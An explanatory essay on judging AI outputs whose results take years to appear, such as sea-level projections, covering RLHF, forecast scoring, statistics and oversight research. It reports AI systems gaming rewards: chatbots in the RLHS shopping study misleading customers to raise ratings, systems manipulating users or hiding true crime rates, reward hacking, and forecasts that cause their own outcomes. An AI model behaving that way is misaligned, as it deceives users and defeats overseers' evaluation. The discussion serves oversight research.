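# Evaluating AI on tasks whose outcomes take years to appear, such as climate prediction

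## What makes these tasks hard to judge

Evaluating an AI system means comparing its output with a standard for good results. People can often do this right away, for example by running tests on a program or having a bilingual reader check a translation. But with a projection of the climate in 2080 or advice on a pension reform, years will pass before anyone can tell whether the output was good. The outcome delay is the time between an AI output and the event or measurement that shows whether it was good. A long delay is a problem for the people who use the output, and also for developers, because they train language models largely on people's judgments of the models' answers.

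Suppose someone asks a language model how far the seas will rise by 2100, and the model answers "about 0.6 metres". A rater has to mark that answer long before 2100, and would probably compare it with the Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Relative to the average level of 1995–2014, the IPCC gives a likely rise by 2100 of 0.28–0.55 m if emissions are very low, 0.32–0.62 m if they are low, 0.44–0.76 m if they are intermediate and 0.63–1.01 m if they are very high. The model's answer falls within the ranges for low and intermediate emissions but outside the other two. "Likely" here means between the 17th and 83rd percentiles, according to the US government page *IPCC projection of global mean sea level under different SSPs*, so roughly one result in three should fall outside the range even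 if the assessment is sound. The IPCC also could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m under very high emissions, because scientists understand the break-up of ice sheets poorly. A rater who marks down an answer of 1.8 m for being outside the range is therefore penalising the model for a possibility that the IPCC left open, though with low confidence.

The reference used to judge a prediction also changes over time. *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, an August 2021 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, begins by noting that the IPCC had again raised its sea level projections for 2100. The meaning of "likely" had also changed. The post points out that the previous assessment had called the 5–95% span of its models the likely range. A rater working from the older report could have given the same answer a different mark.

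### Forecasts, projections and forcing

The model's answer, "0.6 metres by 2100", doesn't specify a scenario, so it reads as a forecast, while the ranges that the rater looks up are projections. The IPCC's glossary distinguishes the two. A climate prediction, or forecast, is an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. A climate projection is the simulated response to a stated scenario of future emissions, greenhouse-gas concentrations and land use, and that scenario may not come about.

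Climate scientists label the scenarios partly by their forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming or cooling and is measured in watts per square metre. The last number in a label such as SSP5-8.5 is the approximate forcing that the scenario reaches in 2100. For comparison, the IPCC estimates that human activity had produced a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre by 2019, relative to 1750, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48. The IPCC's assessment gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so a rater cannot combine the ranges into a single forecast without estimating future emissions, which requires judgments about politics and economics as much as about ice.

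A projection can also have the physics right and still get the sea level in 2100 wrong, because emissions differed from those used in the projection. To score it fairly, an evaluator would have to work out what the same method gives for the emissions that actually occurred.

Waiting ten years may not help a rater much, because climate scenarios differ little in the near term. The IPCC's best estimates of warming since 1850–1900 range from 1.5 to 1.6°C across its five main scenarios for 2021–2040, but from 1.4 to 4.4°C for 2081–2100. Sea level projections also differ little between scenarios over the next few decades and diverge increasingly after 2050. A forecast that looks excellent in 2035 could therefore still be heading toward almost any of these late-century outcomes.

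### Delay, research and knowledge

Someone rating the sea-level answer faces three obstacles. The result won't be known for years, judging the answer sooner takes extensive research, and the rater may know less than the system does. Each obstacle can occur without the others, though people often group them together when they call a task "hard".

Delay alone can make a task hard to judge. For example, a system might forecast a small town's population in 2040 by drawing a straight line through the last four census counts. The rater can easily understand the method, can redo it in a minute and knows as much about the town as the system does. But the rater cannot know whether the forecast is accurate until 2040.

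A system's summary of the records of a long public inquiry is hard to judge only because checking it takes research. All the evidence needed is already on paper, and a reader without special training could check the summary sentence by sentence, but it would take weeks. Evaluators therefore have to limit how much they check, and *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, accordingly measures how much human review systems need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports one of its results, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy without help, but one needed 39.2% human review to reach a reliability target of 76% and the other needed 29.6%. A system's accuracy without help is thus a poor guide to how much checking it will need.

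The gap in knowledge can also occur without a long wait for the outcome. An amateur may have no means of judging a Go program's move, but the game ends within the hour and the rules determine who won. Similarly, someone who cannot read computer code can still run much of it and see what happens. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI, calls this an outcome-based evaluation and warns that for many questions no good one exists.

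The gap may cause harm where no such check exists. In one experiment Leike describes, researchers trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model did better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that training on ordinary human ratings will stop working well once models become more capable than their raters. He cautioned that people differ from small models, and that in 2024 hired raters could usually still tell a good response from a bad one.

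More time makes it easier for raters to do the necessary research, and better-informed raters close some of the gap in knowledge, but neither lets them check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome. Leike mentions a standard way to test supervision methods, which is to pay more expert people for better labels and compare. This doesn't work for sea level in 2100, because even the leading expert can offer only an opinion, though perhaps a very good one, rather than a verified label. Leike also argues that evaluating work should be easier than producing it. This seems right for bugs in a program, which are easier to confirm than to find. It is less clear for forecasts, because a rater has to do much of the work of making a projection to judge whether 0.6 m is a better answer than 0.8 m.

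Delay and vagueness are separate problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. A sea-level forecast has a clear criterion, because it can eventually be compared with measurements from tide gauges and satellites. Advice on a pension reform is fuzzy as well as slow to judge, because in thirty years people may know what happened to pensioners' incomes and still disagree on whether the advice was good.

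### How ratings become behaviour

The rater's mark matters because developers use it to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two or more answers to the same question and a person says which is better. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, so they don't need a person for every judgment. The first model then answers many questions, the reward model scores each answer, and the developers' software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

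When a model is trained on human ratings of its sea-level predictions, no measurement of the sea enters the training. If raters prefer a single confident figure with a mention of the IPCC to a wide range with caveats, training makes confident single figures more common, whichever kind of answer is nearer the truth. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback optimises work to appear correct to its judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI-generated safety research, but the same mechanism applies wherever raters cannot see an error, and no rater can see an error that will first show in 2100. They add that in most fields repeated trial corrects mistakes of judgment, and does so best where hypotheses are easy to test. When outcomes take decades, developers will have retired the model long before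 the correction arrives, and they can learn little from the few results that come in early.

Two kinds of feedback could in principle guide the training. Outcome feedback scores an output by what happened after it was used, while process feedback scores the reasoning or steps behind it before any result is known. A score based only on how plausible an answer sounds is neither kind. For the sea-level answer, outcome feedback means comparing 0.6 m with measurements at the end of the century. A rater could give process feedback today, for example by checking whether the model named a scenario and accounted for the main causes of the rise. For 1971–2018, the IPCC attributes 50% of the rise to thermal expansion of sea water, 22% to glaciers, 20% to ice sheets and 8% to changes in water stored on land.

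Developers already use process feedback where they can check a model's steps. For example, process reward models score the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents and ways to prevent them, reports that the evidence for these reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming. A line of algebra can be checked on its own, but the steps in open-ended work often have no labels marking them right or wrong. Estimating how fast an Antarctic glacier will retreat is closer to open-ended work than to algebra.

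### Scoring a probability

Once the outcome is known, evaluators usually give a forecast a numerical score. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, averaged over all the questions. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

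Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event truly has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%. But these scores are averages. On a single question, the exaggerator scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so it takes a series of questions to reveal the exaggeration.

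To score the sea-level answer this way, an evaluator would first have to turn it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the average sea level in 2100 will be more than half a metre above that of 1995–2014, and ask the model for a probability. If the question is conditional on a scenario and the world's emissions follow a different path, evaluators usually void the question and never score the answer.

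### The problem in AI alignment

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an early AI alignment paper to describe the problem of slow results, sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can compute the signal for a game of Go, and people can supply it for labelling images or driving "well". The paper calls a further group of tasks "beyond human scale" and gives long-term prediction and the design of a transit system as examples. People might judge performance on such tasks in the very long run, for instance by watching economic growth over several years, but the paper describes such feedback as "very slow to learn from".

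In the transit example, developers could train a model to imitate human judgments of two competing designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. They could instead train it on how transit systems fared in the long term, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues observed that in practice people find a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want, and that a system pursuing the proxy hard enough can break that correlation. For example, a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them.

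The paper proposed breaking a hard question into easier ones that people and AI assistants can answer. It tested this on five algorithmic puzzles with computable answers, using a hand-written program in place of the human, and acknowledged that these tests don't show whether people can break up real-world tasks. It identified long-term prediction as a problem but did not test a method on it. Its category of tasks beyond human scale also combines different obstacles, since a task could belong there because its results are slow or because one person cannot take in all the evidence.

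Research on the problem has since mostly been called scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. Definitions tend to stress the gap in ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Anthropic's researchers gave people an unreliable chatbot to help them answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, a timed reading test on long texts. With the chatbot's help, people did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done unaided.

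That is encouraging for the other two obstacles. The exam questions cover subjects people do not know, and the time limit stands in for research they lack the resources to do. But the researchers needed the answer keys to both tests to measure any improvement, so the result is not direct evidence about delay. It also does not hold everywhere. *READY or Not* cites later studies in which people working with an AI system did not reliably beat the better of the two working alone, and warns that compulsory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking.

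The term "long-horizon" can cause confusion because it often describes agents, AI systems that carry out a task by themselves over many steps and perhaps many hours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses it in this sense and discusses the risk that an early mistake spreads into later steps or that the agent drifts from its goal. Those problems arise while the system works, whereas outcome delay begins when the work is finished. An agent may spend a day on a program that a test suite scores in a minute, while a model can take seconds to write a sea-level prediction that takes years to check.

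## What delay does to feedback, in theory

In principle, developers could wait for the outcomes and train on them. They could collect thousands of ten-year forecasts from a model in 2026, score them in 2036 and then adjust the model. But the delay would leave them with few rounds of training and few independent outcomes. The model would probably be obsolete before its scores arrived, and its mistakes might already have caused harm. If the model had given advice, developers would also never observe how the alternatives would have turned out.

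### Three rounds in thirty years

With a ten-year delay, developers can complete only three rounds of training in thirty years, ending in 2036, 2046 and 2056. Asking more questions in each round would measure the current model better, but it would not show whether the last adjustment had helped. The developers could start a new batch of forecasts every year and get annual scores from 2036, but each year's scores would describe a model from a decade earlier, and the effect of any adjustment would still take ten years to show. Training on raters' judgments involves no such wait, and a single run can include thousands of small adjustments.

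Scores for a retired model could still help developers choose between methods, but only if newer models work similarly enough for the results to apply to them. Climate scientists have the same difficulty, since they have usually replaced a climate model by the time observations can test its projections.

Mistakes can also cause harm before anyone discovers them. Suppose a city builds a sea wall for a rise of 0.6 m, and tide gauges later show that the sea is heading for 1 m. The measurements will improve the next forecast, but by then people have built homes behind the wall. Carlsmith (2025) makes a similar point about AI research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. If an AI system's error spoils an ordinary training run, researchers lose some time and try again, but they may not get another try if the error is in a safety case (an argument that a system will not behave catastrophically).

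### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Chance makes it hard to tell a better forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and developers want to know which has the lower Brier score in the long run. For each question, they subtract one model's score from the other's. The average of these differences estimates the true gap, d. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, their average over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n.

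By convention, the developers treat a gap as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if the models were equally good. They also want a good chance of noticing a gap that exists. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). Setting d equal to 2.8s/√n and solving for n gives:

n = (2.8s/d)²

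If s is 0.15 and d is 0.01, the developers need about 1,760 questions. Halving d quadruples that number. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites results from the forecasting benchmark *ForecastBench* (2024) in which the general public scored around 0.121 and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, scored 0.096. A gap of 0.01 is 40% of the difference between those scores. With the same s, detecting the full difference of about 0.025 would still take about 280 questions.

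A value like 0.15 could come from a question on which one model assigns a probability of 60% and the other 75%. The second model scores better by about 0.10 if the event happens (0.0625 against 0.16) and worse by about 0.20 if it doesn't (0.5625 against 0.36). If the event has a 50% chance of happening, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of exactly 0.15. The difference on a single question is therefore ten or twenty times the gap that the developers are looking for.

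Models that give similar probabilities have a smaller s. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, shows that for a given set of questions, s cannot exceed the typical difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. But as models become more similar, the gap d shrinks faster than s. If one model always states the true probability and the other is always 10 percentage points off, d is 0.1², or 0.01, and the comparison takes up to about 780 questions. If the other model is only 5 points off, it takes up to about 3,100.

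Real contests often fall well short of these numbers. For forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1, *Who has the best probabilities?* calculates that 100 questions give reasonable evidence of a difference in skill only if the scores are more than 0.02 apart. It also reports a tournament won by 0.002. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, whose benchmark compares AI agents with prices on a prediction market, calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many, or roughly 1,400. This is close to the figure of 1,760 and implies a slightly smaller s.

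The size of s can determine whether a study's result is statistically significant. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation between language models improves their forecasts, using 202 questions from a 2025 tournament. It measured accuracy with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Deliberation between different models lowered the average loss by 0.020 when they shared the same information and by 0.022 when each had different information. Only the smaller improvement was statistically significant, because the change in loss varied half as much from question to question in that setting.

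### When outcomes move together

The formula above assumes that each question provides independent evidence. Developers could write 1,760 questions about 2036 and ask them all at once, but those questions would not meet that assumption. One deep recession, for example, would affect unemployment, emissions, tax revenue and migration together, so a model that had underestimated the risk of recession would do badly on all of them.

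Suppose the score differences on any two questions have a correlation r. The variance of their average is then larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,760 questions are worth about 95. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. The smallest gap that the developers can reliably detect rises from 0.01 to about 0.043, and no number of extra questions will bring it below 0.042. To detect a gap of 0.01 they would need a correlation below about 0.0006.

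The value of 0.01 is an illustration, not a measurement. The formula assumes that every pair of questions has the same correlation and that the difference between the two models' scores has the same spread on every question, but real questions fall into groups that are closely related internally and only loosely related to each other. Because the correlation is between these score differences, a recession that worsens both models' scores equally cancels out. The calculation of 1,760 assumes that the developers know s in advance and that the questions are a fair sample of those they care about.

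Related questions make test scores less precise, even when there is no delay. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined tests in which several questions concern the same passage, or in which one question appears in several languages. When he accounted for these groups, the standard error on one reading test was about three times what the usual formula gave, equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. Miller also recommends asking a model the same question several times to average out the randomness in its answers. This helps with forecasts too, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from seeing each event happen only once.

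Test designers can fix the problem by adding passages, but forecasts about 2036 can be checked against only one version of that year. Developers can still spread their questions across subjects and countries, as *ForecastBench* does. *ForecastBench* treats questions as independent in its statistical tests and acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in differences between models, though it finds the variety of its questions somewhat reassuring. Variety probably offers less protection over decades, since wars, economic growth and new technologies have time to affect nearly every subject.

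### Alternatives nobody tried

Evaluators can use one outcome to score any number of forecasts of it. For example, measuring sea level rise in 2100 will give the error of a 0.6 m forecast and of a 0.8 m forecast. They can't score alternative pieces of advice this way, because they can observe only what followed from the advice that people took.

Suppose a government follows a model's recommendation to raise the retirement age instead of pension contributions. Thirty years later, pensioners' incomes are 20% higher. The reform may have caused the increase, but incomes might have risen by 30% if the government had raised contributions instead. Measuring the reform's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. RLHF depends on comparing two answers to the same question, but here only one answer has an observable result.

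When decisions are small and frequent, developers can get around this by giving randomly chosen groups different advice and comparing the results. Carlsmith notes that economists often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit their theories to existing data. An evaluator could compare the country with others that kept their old pension systems, but would have to assume that all of the countries would have developed similarly if none had changed its system. That assumption becomes harder to defend over time.

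### Which decision caused the result

Even a clear result may not show which parts of the advice were good. AI researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which of many decisions caused an outcome. Suppose a pension reform combines ten choices. Each good choice adds one point to an index of pensioners' welfare, and each bad one subtracts a point. There are 1,024 possible combinations of good and bad choices, but the evaluator sees only a single number at the end.

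A simple learning method credits every choice in a reform that turned out well, including the bad ones. These errors average out over many reforms if the choices vary independently. If each reform has ten choices, and the good and bad versions of each choice differ by 2 points, then the nine choices not being tested add random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting one choice's effect with 80% power would take about 70 reforms, or nearly 800 if each reform had a hundred choices. An analyst who knew that the effects add up could estimate all ten together, but would still need at least ten results.

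*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents that work through many steps. It finds that a single score at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers are responding by scoring individual steps. It also warns that if developers train and evaluate agents with step scores that rest on the same assumptions about progress, the training and the evaluation may contain the same errors. Researchers can run agents again to collect more results, but with pension reforms, step scores would have to replace nearly all of the missing outcomes.

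### Forecasts that change what they predict

Delay also gives people time to react to a forecast, which can change the outcome. A city that expects a flood may build defences, and depositors who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money. In such cases an honest forecast may not get the best score.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write the expected Brier score as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the stated probability and q is the true one. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, by being honest. But if the forecast affects q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the outcome more certain. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the forecaster says 30%, but a forecast of 95% would start a run and raise the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected score is 0.21 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so training on the score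 would favour the forecast that starts the run.

A useful warning can score badly because people act on it. If a forecaster gives an epidemic an 80% chance, and the government responds with measures that cut the chance to 10%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.58. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% would get 0.25. Climate projections partly avoid this problem because they are conditional on a stated path of emissions.

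### The Moon landing reply

Carlsmith argues that good evaluation matters for automating any kind of work, because developers can train on it directly or use it to see which of their changes help. He makes this argument while asking how developers could get AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make such systems behave as intended. Some work that is hard to judge at first has a measurable result in the end, as when a business strategy makes money. But training on such distant rewards can be slow, because each round has to wait for the one before it, and examples can be scarce. Carlsmith also discusses some people's doubt that this scarcity is much of an obstacle.

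In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that people went to the Moon without training on Moon landings, using the same kind of brain that humans have had for millennia. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the reader said, nobody could ever decide to make a billion dollars and succeed. The reader imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising it a reward once its owner could withdraw $1 billion, after a further year of checks for lawbreaking. If the system wanted the reward and could plan that far ahead, the reader argued, nobody would need to evaluate its work along the way.

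A system can do well at something it never trained on. Language models, for example, regularly handle requests that appear nowhere in their training data. Chen and colleagues also cite measurements in which the length of task that leading models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, although they caution that it's unclear how well this carries over to messier work. So a model could in principle learn to forecast the year 2100 well without ever seeing a result from that year.

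But the engineers who worked on the Moon landings had plenty of quick feedback. They could fire engines on the ground and fly missions that stopped short of landing. They also relied on laws of motion that scientists had tested for centuries. Climate scientists have some of these advantages. They can measure how much water expands when it warms, but they cannot rehearse the collapse of an Antarctic ice sheet. People advising on pensions can test even less in advance. Chen and colleagues count something as a task only if it has a completion criterion that someone can check, so progress on such tasks is weak evidence about work whose results nobody can check yet.

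Being able to do something also doesn't mean being able to show it beforehand. Humans planned the Moon landings but also made many long-term plans that failed, and they often found out which plans would work by waiting. If one model predicts 0.6 m of sea-level rise and another predicts 0.8 m, the developers need to know whether either model is a good long-range forecaster, and knowing that such a forecaster could exist doesn't help them much.

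Another weakness of the billion-dollar example is that it assumes a system that already pursues the distant reward and can plan for it. Developers would first have to create such a system, using feedback that arrives sooner. The reader also made an exception for work like designing bridges, where failure is distant and catastrophic. Much of the climate advice that governments need falls under that exception. Carlsmith remarked in the thread that judging whether a long-term plan is good need not be a long-term task, and that a system could do it in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy. The judge therefore doesn't need long-term goals of its own, but it still needs some way to determine which plans work.

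### The pull of what is easy to measure

Developers who cannot wait for the outcomes they care about will probably train on something they can measure sooner. Christiano (2019) worries about the consequences in *What failure looks like*. A system can try many messages to persuade someone to vote for a candidate and keep the ones that work. It cannot use trial and error in the same way to help that person decide whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society they want. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

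People already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap, because it lets developers search huge numbers of strategies for the one that scores best. At first, people will notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As systems grow more complex, people will increasingly need AI to make the corrections, and they will choose that AI by its measured results too. Christiano expects that the measures will eventually stop reflecting what people wanted, perhaps without any single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

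A milder version of this pull already affects the evaluation of forecasts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists "timely resolution" among the main qualities of a good test question. This is practical, but it means that developers learn most about forecasts that resolve soon, which are also the easiest to train on. A 2026 forum post, *takes on automating alignment*, argues that current models are good at long tasks when they have a number to raise or lower. It adds that these set-ups easily lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers intended.

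Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought Christiano's claim was exceptional and needed much stronger evidence. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people tend to restrict the harmful uses. Search engines, for instance, mostly optimise for things that are easy to measure and have still given people better access to information. Ngo also doubted that institutions pursue their metrics hard enough to cause a catastrophe, and wished that politicians would try harder to improve GDP or atmospheric carbon levels.

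One of Ngo's objections to Christiano is that slow feedback would also make it hard for developers to train a system to deceive people for years. A police system that concealed the true crime rate for that long would have to defeat surveys, studies and people's efforts to stop it. Ngo asked how anyone would train a system on whether a type of extortion leads to an arrest months later. He concluded that only a system with broad reasoning ability could carry out such a deception, and he expected that developers could teach a system like that to pursue vaguer and better goals.

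Christiano replied that he meant trial and error by developers, not by the systems themselves, which might understand the world in detail. In his account, developers rely on it because they don't understand what a system is doing, so they choose the systems whose results look good. Ngo then added a note that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed his criticism of it.

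They continued to disagree about what systems would learn from quick feedback and apply to slow tasks. Ngo expected that a system trained to follow instructions on quick tasks would probably also follow them on slow ones. Christiano thought it could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two tendencies would look almost the same during training. They would differ mainly where a rater could not tell a good result from one that only looked good, as often happens when the outcome is decades away.

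Ngo also pointed out that developers can measure a system's behavior far more carefully when judging the finished system than when training it. Thousands of researchers could spend years studying what a widely used system does, and the system would have had little chance to learn to fool them. Christiano expected a smaller difference because developers could, for example, train on 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He asked Ngo to imagine training on people's judgments after a week and testing on their judgments after a year, when their judgment after a century is what matters. Even then, he saw a significant chance that a system would pass the one-year test and later go wrong.

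Ngo's careful studies would be valuable for a pension reform, because some of its effects appear within a few years. They would help less with sea level in 2100, since no study in 2036, however expensive, could include the result. But Christiano had not shown that systems will drift toward what is easy to measure, and he considered it wide open how training carries over to longer periods. If developers really tried to get systems to learn the intended behaviour, he put their chance of success between 25% and 75%.

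## Experiments that compare judgment before and after the result

In Christiano's thought experiment, people judge a system's work after a week and again after a year. Researchers have run smaller versions, in which evaluators rate an output, a result arrives minutes, days or months later, and the same or similar people rate the output again. In the most detailed example, which concerns shopping advice, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) trained some chatbots on ratings from before a customer learned what they had bought, and others on ratings from afterwards.

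### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly rating their guess about what will happen if they follow it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that people often prefer unfinished behaviour when they can imagine it turning out well.

Liang and colleagues define two ways to estimate a person's utility, U, which adds up how good each later moment is for that person and gives distant moments less weight:

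- The foresight value is the average of U over the states of the world that the evaluator believes possible after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the average of U over the states that a world model considers possible. A world model simulates what would follow from an action.

The conversation shapes the evaluator's beliefs, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the evaluator too optimistic. To prevent this, developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot can then still influence what the evaluator buys, but not the simulated result of buying a particular item.

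In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The evaluator also remembers the conversation, so a chatbot's charm could still make the feedback more favorable.

### Training on shopping advice

In the shopping task, a customer chooses between three versions of a product, such as a television, each with a price and eight features. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of all the features, some marked "not specified", but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. The customer then buys one item or nothing. Liang and colleagues built similar tasks for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

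The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory one, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. With immediate feedback, it chose right after the conversations, while with "partial hindsight" it first received information about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the item met the requirement.

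The researchers measured the customer's true utility separately:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the item fails the requirement
- U = (price of the cheapest suitable item) / (price paid) if the item meets it

In one scenario, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model in the usual way, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought an item that failed their requirement. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. A second training method, which learns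 from the comparisons without a reward model, gave a utility of −0.51 with immediate feedback and again 0.18 with partial hindsight.

A utility of 0.18 is still only slightly better than buying nothing. Even perfect advice would have averaged less than 1, because some scenarios offered no suitable item, but the improved chatbots were far from reliable. In one conversation about dishwashers, a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model had adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and found that it met the requirement, but couldn't learn from this that the cheaper one would have met it as well. Governments have the same problem after a pension reform, because they can see how the reform turned out but not whether an alternative would have been better.

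The training, which covered only shopping, also affected performance on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. This gives some support to Ngo's hope that good behaviour carries over, but all of these tasks have answers that someone can check right away.

### The same test with people

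Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B in ten scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers next learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

The first ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the chatbot trained with hindsight, which scored 3.69, compared with 3.74 for the one trained on immediate feedback. In the second ratings, the hindsight chatbot scored 3.71 and the immediate-feedback chatbot scored 2.65. Average utility was 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot and −0.16 with the immediate-feedback chatbot. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to return items, was 23% with the hindsight chatbot and 64% with the immediate-feedback chatbot.

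However, the study took participants about five minutes, and none of them had to use the television afterwards. The researchers also told them what to want, whereas people affected by a pension reform want different things. Most importantly, the product table contained the result before the conversation began, whereas a chatbot can't look up the sea level in 2100. Liang and colleagues distinguish a rater's wrong predictions from a rater's inability to see everything relevant, but the two are hard to separate when the customer is missing a fact that the chatbot has.

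The training relied on a simulated evaluator, so the researchers also checked it against people. They showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B every time. This result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. Simulated evaluators can also fail on less clear-cut tasks. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested how well four language models could predict whether real users would like parts of a research tool's personalised output. None did better than a rule that always gives the more common answer.

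### When the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B, a weaker world model, simulate the outcomes for its own training. Utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

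A weak simulator was good enough for shopping, where it mainly had to identify whether an item had a certain feature. But an error that is unaffected by the chatbot's words can still depend on the action the chatbot recommends. Suppose the world model estimates the utility of action a as U(a) + e(a), where U(a) is the true utility and e(a) is the error. Training favours recommending the action with the highest estimate, even if it ranks highest only because e(a) is large. Running thousands of simulations averages out random errors but leaves any consistent bias.

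Suppose the city choosing the height of its sea wall has a 40% chance of being flooded by rising seas if it builds a low wall, but the world model underestimates ice loss and puts the chance at 10%. A flood would cost 10 units, and a higher wall that prevents it costs an extra 2. In the simulations, the low wall leads to an average loss of 1 unit, so it looks better than paying 2 for the higher wall. Its true average loss is 4. A chatbot trained on these simulated outcomes would learn to recommend the low wall without having misled any evaluator.

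Even with a perfect world model, the form of the feedback could cause the same mistake. If an evaluator sees one simulated future at a time and picks the better result, the low wall will win in the 60% of futures without a flood, even though it costs twice as much on average. This happens because the comparisons record which wall did better but not by how much. Developers could avoid the mistake by showing evaluators many futures at once or by asking them to score the size of the losses.

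*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes a related weakness of learning only from results. Standard training methods give the same signal to a system that judged its chances well and a system that got lucky, if both produce the same outcome.

### A climate question has no product table

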